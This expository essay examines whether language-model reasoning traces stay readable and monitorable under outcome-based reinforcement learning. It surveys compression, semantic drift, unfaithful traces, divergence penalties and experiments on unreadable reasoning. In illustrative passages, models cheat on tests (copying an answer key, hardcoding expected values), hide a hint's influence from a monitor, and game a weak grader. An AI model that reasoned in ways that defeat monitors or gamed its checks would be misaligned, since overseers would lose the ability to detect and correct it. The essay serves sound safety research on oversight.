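# Whether AI reasoning stays readable as outcome-based reinforcement learning scales

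## How reasoning traces are trained, and what readable means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before it answers. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run from a single line to many thousands of words. Writing it helps the model with mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps. A person, or a second model acting as a monitor, can also read the trace and notice a mistake or a plan to cheat.

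Developers train reasoning models partly with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its final result without scoring the reasoning that led to it. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning traces will stay readable as this training scales, and understanding the disagreement requires knowing how each stage of training affects them.

### From raw text to a trace

Before a model can process a question such as "What is 17 × 24?", software cuts it into tokens: words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The network uses the tokens so far to compute the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the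 network again. The model uses the same vocabulary for its reasoning trace as for its answer, so a trace can contain anything the model can write, including code and foreign words.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Beam's run covered 23.8 trillion tokens, of which English web pages and code made up about 35% each and scientific and technical material 24%. A collection like that includes worksheets that work through "17 × 24" step by step and forum posts that give only the answer, 408. A freshly pretrained model may continue "17 × 24" with the working, with the answer alone, or with ten more exercises. In each case it tends to write as people do, a tendency called the pretraining prior.

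The next stage is mid-training, which *OctoThinker* (2025) defines as needing less computing and data than pretraining but more than the training that follows. Mid-training for the open model Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens, compared with up to 5.9 trillion in pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes deliberately including thinking traces in the mix. Reflection rewrote technical passages as tutorials and discussions that break a problem up, try an approach and revise it. A document of this kind might read: "Split 24 into 20 and 4. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 408. Check: 17 × 25 = 425, minus 17 is 408." A model trained on many such documents will tend to produce traces in the same style.

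Other models write much of this material, and training one model on another's text is called distillation. Reflection used several open models to write it so that no single model's quirks would dominate. Mid-training also affects whether the later reinforcement learning works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the same recipe produced strong gains on Qwen models, whose mid-training included a lot of reasoning, and failed on Llama models, whose mid-training lacked it.

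Supervised fine-tuning then shows the model complete examples in the format that the developer wants: the question, a marker that opens the reasoning, a worked trace, a closing marker, and "408". The model still learns by predicting the next token, so each word of the example trace is a target. Beam had only a short phase of this, on examples that an earlier version of the model had generated and Reflection had filtered for correctness and quality. (Olmo 3 adds a round of preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.)

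In reinforcement learning, the model gets the question without any example text, writes its own trace and answer several times, and a program checks whether each answer is 408. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at its tasks during this stage, over four weeks on about 10,500 graphics processors. Its pretraining used 6,144 processors of the same type for slightly less time. The balance between pretraining and later training varies a good deal between developers. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, everything up to the end of base training took about 47 days, and all later training took about nine.

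### What the reward acts on

Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer. The model, with parameters $\theta$, is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta$ over text. It samples $z$ given $x$, and then $y$ given both. Outcome-based training maximises the average reward

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

where $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trace affects which answer comes out, but it does not appear inside $R$.

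To raise $J$, the training program follows its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases the average reward fastest. The basic policy-gradient expression for it is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R(y)-b)\Big(\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})+\sum_s\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x,z,y_{<s})\Big)\Big]$$

$z_t$ is the $t$-th token of the trace, $z_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the model's usual score on the question. The sums arise because the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Each term in the sums is the direction of change in the model's parameters that makes one token more likely at its position. The same number, $R(y)-b$, multiplies every term, so when $y$ is right, the update pushes up the probability of every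 token in $z$, whatever $z$ contains.

A common version of the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes four attempts at 17 × 24:

| Trace | Answer | Reward | Weight on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408" | 408 | 1 | +0.58 |
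| "17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58, total 408" | 408 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Correct steps that begin in English and finish in Chinese | 408 | 1 | +0.58 |
| A careful explanation in full sentences, with a slip in the last addition | 398 | 0 | −1.73 |

When the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces a trace that reaches the right answer through two canceling errors exactly as much as one that reaches it through sound reasoning. It also makes a careful, well-written explanation less likely if its final answer is wrong.

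One batch is a poor guide to a whole run, though. If a choice of words doesn't affect the chance of a right answer, training pushes it up and down by amounts that cancel on average, though never exactly, since every run is finite. Words that do help get a net push upwards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares traces to activations, the numbers a network computes internally, because training supervises neither directly and shapes both through what they contribute to a rewarded answer.

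Practical recipes add further terms. For its model R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek subtracted a penalty for departing from a reference copy of the model, and a penalty of this sort does act on the tokens of the trace. But DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001. It also reports that DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not hold the model to a fixed reference.

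### Readable, faithful, monitorable

Readability, which many papers call legibility, is how well a person or another model can follow a reasoning trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) counts a trace as legible if someone with the same language abilities as the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning without help. Even confused or mistaken reasoning is legible if the reader can follow it.

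Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model answers 408 to a multiplication question, but when the question includes the remark "my professor thinks it's 418", it writes out a multiplication that ends in 418 and never mentions the professor. That trace is readable, but it omits what determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the trace alone cannot establish faithfulness, because faithfulness is a relation between a trace and a computation. Since the computation is also hard to read, researchers usually look for inconsistent behaviour, such as an answer that changes with a hint or, in an example from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), the same answer to two questions that require opposite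 answers.

A trace can also be faithful but unreadable. If the model does the multiplication in Chinese and each written step feeds the next, the trace contains the whole computation, but a monitor that reads only English can't use it. Emmons and colleagues allow for a similar case by scoring legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A Chinese trace for an English question gets the lowest legibility score but can still get full marks for coverage.

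Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from what the model writes and does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls it a two-sided property, since it depends on the monitor as well as the model. It also depends on which property the monitor is trying to predict. If the file with the exercise contains the answer key, and the trace reads "key there 408. grab. no calc.", a monitor has all the information it needs to tell whether the model copied the answer, even though the trace is ungrammatical. The trace about the professor's 418 is fluent, but it would not give a monitor all the information it needs to detect outside influence.

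Plain wording also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will succeed. Li and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analyse computer code for security flaws, then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, with only the human grade withheld. Even so, it matched the human grade just 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have scored 53%. In one case, the DeepSeek model clearly but wrongly stated that certain characters in the input would cause a memory overflow, and all three jurors accepted the claim. Finding a technical error is harder than spotting a stated intention to cheat, so this result may not hold for monitoring in general.

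According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), the objective above shapes the trace to help produce a high-reward output, while a monitor uses the trace to predict something about that output. This works when the trace still contains the information the monitor needs, in a form it can use.

### Compression, semantic drift and unwritten reasoning

People who worry about the future of traces often have different changes in mind, and they do not always say which.

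Compression means saying the same thing in fewer tokens, by dropping words, abbreviating or coining terms. "First multiply 17 by 20, which gives 340" becomes "17·20=340", and later perhaps just "340". Some developers encourage this with a length penalty, which lowers the reward as the trace gets longer.

Semantic drift is a gradual change in the words a model uses and what it means by them, whether or not the change saves tokens. If a model came to write "340 beside 68" for "340 plus 68", its traces would be no shorter, but a new reader would have to work out what "beside" meant. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a later talk on the joint paper, Korbak said that models already use words in idiosyncratic ways and that it was unclear how much this hampers monitoring.

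Unwritten reasoning is computation inside the network that leaves no words in the trace. For example, a model might multiply 17 by 24 internally and write "This is a simple product. The answer is 408." Both sentences would pass a readability check. A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning this way. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information passes up through a fixed number of layers each time the network produces a token. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes something down and reads it again. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last, has to pass through the trace. Other architectures can loosen that limit.

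*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes these changes in its list of conditions that monitoring depends on. The first condition is that a trace exists and is necessary for complex reasoning, which is no longer true if a model reasons in internal states. Language drift and compression violate the second condition, that the trace is in readable human language.

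### How the worry arose

A 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, about forty authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, drew attention to this concern. They pointed out that under the older approach, nearly all the pressure on a model's text came from data that people had written or judged. Rewarding correct final answers removes much of that human influence, and they warned that models may then face less pressure to write legibly, especially if developers greatly scale up such training. They also listed direct training on the trace, indirect pressure from training on the outputs, and new architectures as threats. However, they noted that pretraining gives models a strong "natural language prior", which leads them to use their traces much as people use language. In January 2026, the *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* from the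 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned that technical and commercial pressures could eliminate this way of observing a model's reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, was the first openly described reasoning model trained on outcomes. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting markers around its reasoning, but not for the content of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, were often hard to read, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single response. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. For the successor,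 R1, it added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. This is an example of trace supervision, which means any training signal, deliberate or accidental, that acts on the content or style of the trace.

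## The view that training pulls reasoning away from ordinary language

The mixture of English and Chinese in R1-Zero's traces could be a quirk of one base model. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, thinks a model's wording will drift unless something in training prevents it. Apollo studies whether AI systems might covertly pursue their own goals, and its work with OpenAI has let Schoen read many raw traces that the public doesn't normally see. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, his best guess about the odd vocabulary in these traces was that the models have a lot of slack in their reasoning and come up with shorthand that no mechanism corrects.

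A commenter takes the same position in the forum discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours: notes on chain of thought*, a post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. The commenter writes as a co-author of Apollo's work with OpenAI on the reasoning model o3, and repeats a statement from Schoen's account on X. They expect "semantic drift at minimum" by default, plus compression because developers use length penalties, but they do not predict a new alien language. They regard drift as the harder case for readability. In their view, drift matters because it can make a trace unreliable as evidence of misbehaviour well before the text stops looking like English.

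Researchers at OpenAI hold a more guarded version of this view. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues wrote that one should in principle expect reinforcement learning to teach a model to compress its reasoning trace, and that random noise in the updates could slowly make the language drift. But they found no meaningful overall loss of monitorability over two large training runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They stress that two runs are not many, and that nobody knows at what scale monitorability would begin to decline.

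Compression and drift have different causes, so either could happen without the other.

### Compression: when fewer words earn more

Ordinary language is redundant. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess English text one letter at a time, and from their guesses he estimated that each character carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry 4.75 bits per character if every sequence were equally likely. At four characters to a token, Shannon's range comes to between 2.4 and 5.2 bits per token, while a vocabulary the size of Beam's could carry about 17 bits.

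Guan and colleagues infer that a reasoning trace might converge on a more efficient language, because human language is not maximally compressed. The forum post *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* describes an imaginary engineer who resents spending resources on "glue tokens" such as "the" and "is". But this inefficiency shows only that traces could be compressed, and whether training compresses them depends on the reward.

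Suppose the developer subtracts a length penalty of $\lambda$ for each token of the trace. Training then maximises

$$J_\lambda=\mathbb{E}[R(y)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[|z|]$$

where $|z|$ is the number of tokens in the trace. Take any rewording that saves $\Delta$ tokens on average and lowers the chance of a right answer by $\varepsilon$. It changes the objective by $\lambda\Delta-\varepsilon$, so training favours it whenever

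$$\varepsilon<\lambda\Delta.$$

With invented but plausible numbers, let $\lambda$ be 0.0001, so that a thousand tokens cost as much as ten percentage points of accuracy:

| Style of trace | Accuracy | Tokens | Accuracy minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 80% | 2,000 | 0.60 |
| Articles and linking verbs dropped | 79% | 1,700 | 0.62 |
| Private abbreviations as well | 75% | 1,400 | 0.61 |

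Dropping the small words saves 300 tokens, which adds 0.03 to the score, and lowers accuracy by only 0.01, so training favours it. The abbreviations save another 300 tokens but lower accuracy by 0.04, so compression stops at the middle row. If the developer doubled the penalty, the three scores would become 0.40, 0.45 and 0.47, and the abbreviations would score highest. They would also score highest at the original penalty if the model got better at using them with practice and accuracy fell only to 77%.

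The inequality has no term for how hard the trace is for a person to read. If the model can recover a missing word from context and a human can't, deleting the word doesn't reduce the reward. The same goes for remarks that would help a monitor. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "This test looks broken, so I'll write code that just returns the expected value", which is about 20 tokens. Under this penalty, the sentence has to raise the chance of reward by 0.2 percentage points to offset its length. Guan and colleagues predict more generally that training with a length penalty should suppress any information the model doesn't need to write down to reach its answer.

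This argument has limits. The penalty counts tokens, and an abbreviation that looks shorter may not use fewer of them. (1a3orn gives the example of "Dg", which takes two tokens where "Dog" takes one.) A model can also shorten its trace by checking its work once instead of three times, still in ordinary English, and that may save more tokens and do less harm than clipping its grammar. A developer can also set $\lambda$ to zero. Brevity is then not directly rewarded, though Guan and colleagues point out that a trace still has to fit within the model's maximum context, which puts some pressure on the longest traces.

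### Drift: when the wording makes no difference

Compression poorly explains much of the strange text that Schoen has read. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him, noted that the traces repeat the question word for word, which a strong length penalty should have eliminated first. Labenz also wondered why a model would give one word, "illusions", so many meanings when it could assign a precise meaning to each of thousands of rarely used tokens. Schoen agreed that the result looks far from optimal. Another commenter in the thread under 1a3orn's post compares o3's wording to language drift, saying that the model's writing changed slowly because nothing kept its style humanlike.

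That explanation doesn't require the new wording to have any advantage. Suppose a model can join two steps of a calculation with either "so" or "therefore", and the choice doesn't affect the answer. The logit $\theta$, the logarithm of the odds of "therefore" against "so", measures the model's preference. At $\theta=0$ the model uses each word half the time.

By luck, "therefore" will appear a little more often in the successes of one batch and in the failures of the next. Suppose that every update moves $\theta$ up or down by 0.01, at random. The average displacement after $n$ updates is zero, but the typical distance from the start is

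$$0.01\sqrt{n}.$$

After 10,000 updates, about as many as R1-Zero went through, the model's preference between two interchangeable words has typically moved by 1 logit. It then uses one of them 73% of the time, and nobody could have predicted which. In about one case in twenty, the preference moves by 2 logits or more, and the model uses the favored word at least 88% of the time. A language contains many such free choices, including what a word refers to, so even if most of them barely move, a few will move a long way.

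A useful word can also get lost like this. Let $p$ be the probability of "therefore", and suppose now that it does help slightly, raising the expected reward by $g$. The average push on $\theta$ is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,g.$$

At $p=0.5$ this is $0.25g$. If bad luck has already driven the word's probability down to $p=0.001$, it is about $0.001g$, or 250 times weaker, because the model learns only from what it writes during training. With eight attempts at a question and one such choice in each, more than 99% of groups contain no instance of "therefore" and provide no evidence that it works, so a model can keep neglecting a better or clearer word for a very long time.

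Real preferences should drift more slowly near the extremes than in the toy case, because random steps also shrink when a word becomes rare. The step size of 0.01 is an assumption, and with steps of 0.001 the typical displacement after 10,000 updates would be a tenth of a logit, too small to notice. Preferences in a real network are also not independent, since the same parameters affect many words. A random shift in one context could spread to others, or what those contexts require could limit it.

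What matters most is whether anything pulls the preference back. Suppose each update also moves $\theta$ a thousandth of the way back towards zero. The drift then stops growing, and settles at a typical distance of

$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{2\times 0.001}}\approx 0.22\text{ logits},$$

which is a split of about 56% to 44%. So a pull far too weak to see in any single update is enough to contain the walk indefinitely. A penalty for departing from a fixed reference model would supply one. R1-Zero's penalty, with its changing reference, would not. This is why so much in Schoen's argument hangs on the absence of a corrective mechanism. 1a3orn agrees that drift is a distinct threat from compression, but considers it unlikely, given how developers pretrain and mid-train models.

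Schoen also told The Cognitive Revolution that some terms become very frequent during training, and that the model then sometimes finds a use for them. He roughly estimates that these terms make good sense about a third of the time. For example, "illusions" can appear close to its ordinary meaning, in a phrase about giving the illusion of passing a test, but it can also appear in a string of words with no apparent meaning. He thinks the phenomenon falls between pure noise and a deliberate hidden code, much nearer to noise. That is still bad for oversight, because a trace with several possible readings rarely convinces a sceptic that a model meant to do something wrong.

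He does not want developers to clean all of this up. If the model uses a private term to represent something, he would rather see the term. Very tidy traces worry him more than odd ones, because a developer may have got them by training the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

### Language drift before reasoning models

Researchers had met this problem years earlier in small networks that exchanged messages. They first trained these networks, called agents, to produce human language, then used reinforcement learning to improve their score on a shared task. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) cites a 2017 negotiation experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which the agents' language quickly diverged from the human language they had started with. The reward for reaching a deal did not require the agents to bargain in good English.

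Drift is hard to measure in negotiation because there is no correct sentence to compare with what an agent wrote. Lee and colleagues therefore used a translation game, in which one agent translated a French sentence into English and another translated that English into German. Both agents had already been trained for their task on ordinary translations. During the game, the first agent's reward was the log probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, with no separate reward for the English. The second agent kept learning at the same time.

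They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much a translation's words and phrases overlap with those of a reference translation. The German score shows how well the agents did their task, and a fall in the English score shows drift.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German writer learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
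| Both learn, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Added reward for likely English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Added rewards for likely English and for matching an image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose by eight points. When the English writer was frozen, the German score still rose by six points. So training the English writer too lowered the English score by almost 15 points and added about two points to the German score.

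For the fourth row, Lee and colleagues added a reward for English to which a separate language model, trained on Wikipedia text, assigned a high probability. This recovered most of the lost English and also improved the German. If the agents had found a more efficient private language, pushing them back towards English should have made the German worse. The language model did bring in extra knowledge of English, though, which may account for part of the gain. When the language was left to drift, the messages did not get shorter either. The first agent had no incentive to end its sentences and tended to repeat the same token, so Lee and colleagues had to cap the length.

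A sentence can earn a reward for likely English without meaning what the agent was supposed to convey. The paper gives the example of an agent that has to convey two elephants and a lion. With no constraint it might send "floopy globber", and with the language-model reward alone it might send a grammatical sentence about democracy. The researchers' last remedy used the fact that the training sentences were photograph captions. They added a reward for English from which an image-retrieval model could pick out the right photograph. This brought the English score to 23.65, still below where it began.

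*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) reports similar drift in a game about describing pictures. It measures the loss of fluency and grammar, which it calls structural drift, by the probability that a pretrained language model assigns to a message. When the reward changed the captioning model directly, one caption began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. With a penalty for moving away from the original model, the caption for the same picture was a grammatical sentence, "mike is sitting on the tent". A third method left the captioning model unchanged and used the reward only to choose among its captions.

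Another remedy was to keep teaching the language during task training. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) uses the same two stages, training first on language and then on task score, and aims to prevent drift in the second. It combines continued training on human examples with repeated rounds in which one agent learns from another's output. A later review, *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), describes drift in general terms as a decline in the grammar and meaning of a learned language when researchers combine supervised language training with reinforcement learning.

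The experiments closely resemble outcome-based training of reasoning models. In both, a network first learns from human text, then writes an intermediate message that no one scores and is rewarded for what comes after it. The experiments show that starting with human language is not enough to keep a network using it.

Lee's translation agents may not show how fast a large model would drift. Each had a single recurrent layer with 256 units and had learned English from a collection of translated talks. A current model has been trained on trillions of tokens and handles thousands of kinds of task, many of which require ordinary English in the answer. Odd wording would also hurt its reasoning much more, because it learned to draw one conclusion from another almost entirely from text in ordinary words. So $\varepsilon$ in the inequality above is probably larger for such a model than it was for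 Lee's agents, at least at the start. R1-Zero's mixed languages show that large models can drift too, but its traces were still much closer to ordinary language than "floopy globber".

### Does a private code need two learners?

If a person starts writing "beside" for "plus" in their notes, the change only causes mistakes until a colleague reading them learns the new meaning. One might expect the same obstacle to keep reasoning traces in ordinary language, because a model that began to write in a new way would confuse itself, get worse answers, and lose reward.

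The usual reply is that the same weights write and read the trace, so no second model has to learn what it means. If the trace "340 beside 68, total 408" earns a reward, the update makes the model more likely both to write "beside" after 340 and to read it as addition, continuing from "340 beside 68" to 408.

Lee's experiment suggests that language can drift from ordinary usage even when the writer and reader are separate networks with no shared weights. The agents' English deteriorated while their joint performance improved, because the reader was learning from whatever the writer sent.

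A commenter under *The unintelligibility is ours* makes a related point against 1a3orn, who had asked whether any human ever successfully invented a language to solve a problem that wasn't about language. The commenter replies that inventing a language is a separate and strenuous project for a person, whereas training constantly adjusts a language model's representation of tokens as a side effect of learning anything else. Human languages also change gradually, without anyone setting out to invent a new one.

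All this removes the coordination problem, but a new usage still has to work the first time. Suppose the model gets a sum right 90% of the time after writing "plus", and only 30% of the time after an unfamiliar symbol that would save a token. Each use of the symbol lowers expected reward by 0.6, and the shorter trace adds back only 0.0001. Training will make the model less likely to use the symbol long before it has had enough practice to read it, even if the symbol would eventually have been slightly better. Shared weights don't help, because the update strengthens the model's reading of the symbol only when the trace succeeds.

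The changes that can survive training are therefore those the model can already partly interpret, such as a dropped article, a near-synonym, or an abbreviation that is clear from context. This fits Schoen's observation that "illusions" is never used for something wholly unrelated, such as a truck. But many small changes can still take the reasoning far from ordinary language, and the model adapts to each one during training, unlike a human reader or a monitor whose weights stay fixed.

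Some informal evidence suggests that o3's vocabulary isn't a shared code. One participant in the same discussion found that models seem confused by the odd words when a user puts them in a prompt. If the words had settled meanings, a model that writes them should be able to explain them. The commenter who writes as a co-author of the o3 work rejects this test, arguing that OpenAI's models treat the prompt and the trace as separate channels. That is possible, since a network can learn to interpret the same word differently in different places. If so, asking a model to translate its own trace may not work.

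The reassuring results may also depend on who reads a drifting trace. Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, as their main monitor. They acknowledge that OpenAI's models may have scored too high because they share grammars or idiosyncrasies with the monitor. A monitor from the same family could follow wording that a human or another company's model would not understand.

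## The view that pretraining keeps reasoning in ordinary language

1a3orn and Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, expect reasoning traces to stay close to human language even as outcome-based training grows. 1a3orn doubts that models will invent a new language to reason in, at least before AI far exceeds human ability. Roger predicted, with 70% confidence, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro would understand the topics of at least 99% of the reasoning traces from all ordinary transformers trained in 2025 and 2026. His forecast excluded models whose traces someone had deliberately made harder to understand. Roger picked the 99% standard because it is simple. It is also modest, since a monitor could recognise the topic of a trace and still miss a plan to cheat.

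The view combines two independent claims. These are that a model would gain little by reasoning in something other than ordinary language, and that it would be hard to train a model to do so even if the gain were large.

### What a new language would offer

A model learns to reason by predicting human text, so the associations it relies on are tied to human words. After "the two angles are equal", the model can predict a lot about what might follow because its training included many proofs with that phrase. An invented symbol for equal angles would not have appeared in that training, so the model would have to learn the same associations from rewards alone.

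Roger tried to teach an unfamiliar code to Llama 3-8B, an open model, and some medium-sized Anthropic models. He trained them on text in which a random name stood for each letter, without showing them any translations. After about 160 million tokens, the models still predicted the coded text badly, and their answers to coded questions were mostly gibberish when decoded. They did not have this trouble with codes common on the internet. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) likewise found that current models struggle to reason in ciphered text. Roger calls his own experiments quick and was unsure why the names were so much harder than other codes that break words into equally awkward tokens.

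One forum participant objected that the worry is about training settling on a code that comes more naturally to a model than English does, and that nobody expects an arbitrary one. Roger agreed that his experiments couldn't rule out such a code, but he couldn't think of a plausible example and saw no strong reason to expect one.

1a3orn compares models with people, who add notation to a language but don't invent a new language to solve a problem. Calculus came with new symbols, but mathematicians still write the sentences around them in English or French. Lojban, a constructed language, was meant to be less ambiguous than natural ones, yet it has played no part in important scientific discoveries. 1a3orn expects models to do much the same as people, adding terms such as "Watchers" for the program that grades them, and doesn't think that new jargon makes a new language.

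Others in these discussions point to programming languages and formal logic, which people invented to solve problems. One of them imagines an island society that devotes itself to chess for 10,000 years, and guesses that its language would change quite a bit. 1a3orn could accept both examples, since programmers still discuss their code in ordinary sentences and the islanders presumably would too. But a few private terms can be enough to defeat a monitor if the model states its plan in them. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument against a wholly new language than against semantic drift, which is what Schoen and others predict. 1a3orn's case against drift is much weaker. Besides the training methods mentioned earlier, it rests only on how readily networks change, and 1a3orn admits not having argued the point.

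1a3orn also thinks traces could become far denser and still be English. An essay by George Orwell or the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot conveys much more per sentence than a typical trace does, and people can still read it. If training doesn't penalize length, a model may not even need the extra density, because it can write longer traces, and each token gives the network another round of computation.

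### How much a divergence penalty protects

Even if another style of reasoning earned more reward, a penalty for moving away from the starting model might keep the trace in English. How well this works depends on how strong the penalty is.

Suppose a model has only to choose a style $s$ for its trace. Let $\pi_0(s)$ be the probability that the starting model uses that style, $R(s)$ the average reward for traces written in it, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

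$$\sum_s \pi(s)R(s)-\beta\sum_s \pi(s)\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_0(s)}.$$

The second sum is the divergence between the trained model and the starting one. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one style to another can't improve the total, so $R(s)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_0(s)}$ must be the same for every style. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(s)\propto\pi_0(s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

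*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula for individual responses. The formula keeps the starting model's preferences but multiplies them by an exponential function of the reward.

Now take a style that is $10^{20}$ times less likely than English at the start. It overtakes English only if its average reward is higher by more than

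$$\beta\ln(10^{20})\approx 46\beta.$$

Long traces easily produce factors as large as $10^{20}$. If the starting model has a 4.5% chance of returning to plain English at each token, its chance of maintaining the style for 1,000 tokens is $0.955^{1000}$, or about $10^{-20}$.

| Penalty strength β | Gain needed if the style is 10⁵ times less likely | Gain needed if it is 10²⁰ times less likely |
|---|---|---|
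| 0.1 | 1.15 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.046 |

A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so no style can gain more than 1. The strongest penalty in the table therefore rules out both styles. To offset the penalty, the less likely style would have to raise accuracy by 46 percentage points at a setting of 0.01, but by fewer than five at 0.001, R1-Zero's setting.

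R1-Zero's actual protection was even weaker because DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which divides the 10,400 steps of training into 26 periods. If training reached the optimum in each period, the exponential factors would multiply, and the gain needed would fall to 0.046/26, or about 0.002. Real training doesn't reach the optimum in 400 steps, but the calculation shows how weakly a moving reference constrains the model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that once β is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs any difference in closeness to the original model. Some training recipes omit the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

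So a weak penalty does not protect English, and the view has to rest mainly on exploration.

### What the model has to write first

The formula gives the end point of training with unlimited attempts, but an actual run learns only from what the model writes. Beam made about $10^8$ attempts during reinforcement learning, so a style with a probability of $10^{-20}$ per attempt would have had about one chance in a trillion of appearing even once. Training would almost certainly never have reinforced that style, even if it could have raised accuracy by 50 points.

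Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a version of this for a simplified class of models. They define a coverage coefficient $C$, the largest factor by which the best penalised model raises the probability of any response over the starting model. Roughly, this is how many responses one must draw before a good one turns up by chance. Any method that explores by sampling from the model then needs a number of samples of at least the order of

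$$\min\left\{C,\;\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right)\right\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With $R_{\max}=1$ and β at 0.01, the second term is about $10^{43}$. If the best model writes mostly in the unlikely style, $C$ is at least about $10^{20}$, and that is the limit that matters.

A small experiment shows the same obstacle at far less extreme odds. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular line from a film. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the line made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Another model, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. At that rate one attempt in 200 should succeed, so a longer run with more attempts might have worked, but a comparable increase would not be enough for a style with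 odds of $10^{-20}$.

### Rewarding a model for unreadable reasoning

Roger tested whether reinforcement learning could produce reasoning that works but that people can't read. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems. It was rewarded for right answers and for reasoning that looked little like mathematics a person could understand. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded the reasoning on a sliding scale, so the model could earn partial credit. In some runs, a right answer counted only if the reasoning was unreadable enough. Roger also told the model in the prompt that its reasoning could be weird and didn't have to make sense to people.

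The model learned to get high marks from the weaker of two graders without making its reasoning unreadable. Against the stronger grader, Roger found no reasoning that was both unreadable and useful, even after about 4,000 steps, four million attempts and a billion generated tokens. The model got stuck writing unreadable text that barely improved its answers. Its accuracy rose slowly but stayed close to that of a model trained to answer without any reasoning, and the small gap didn't grow. Even the longest run never approached the accuracy of very short runs with readable reasoning.

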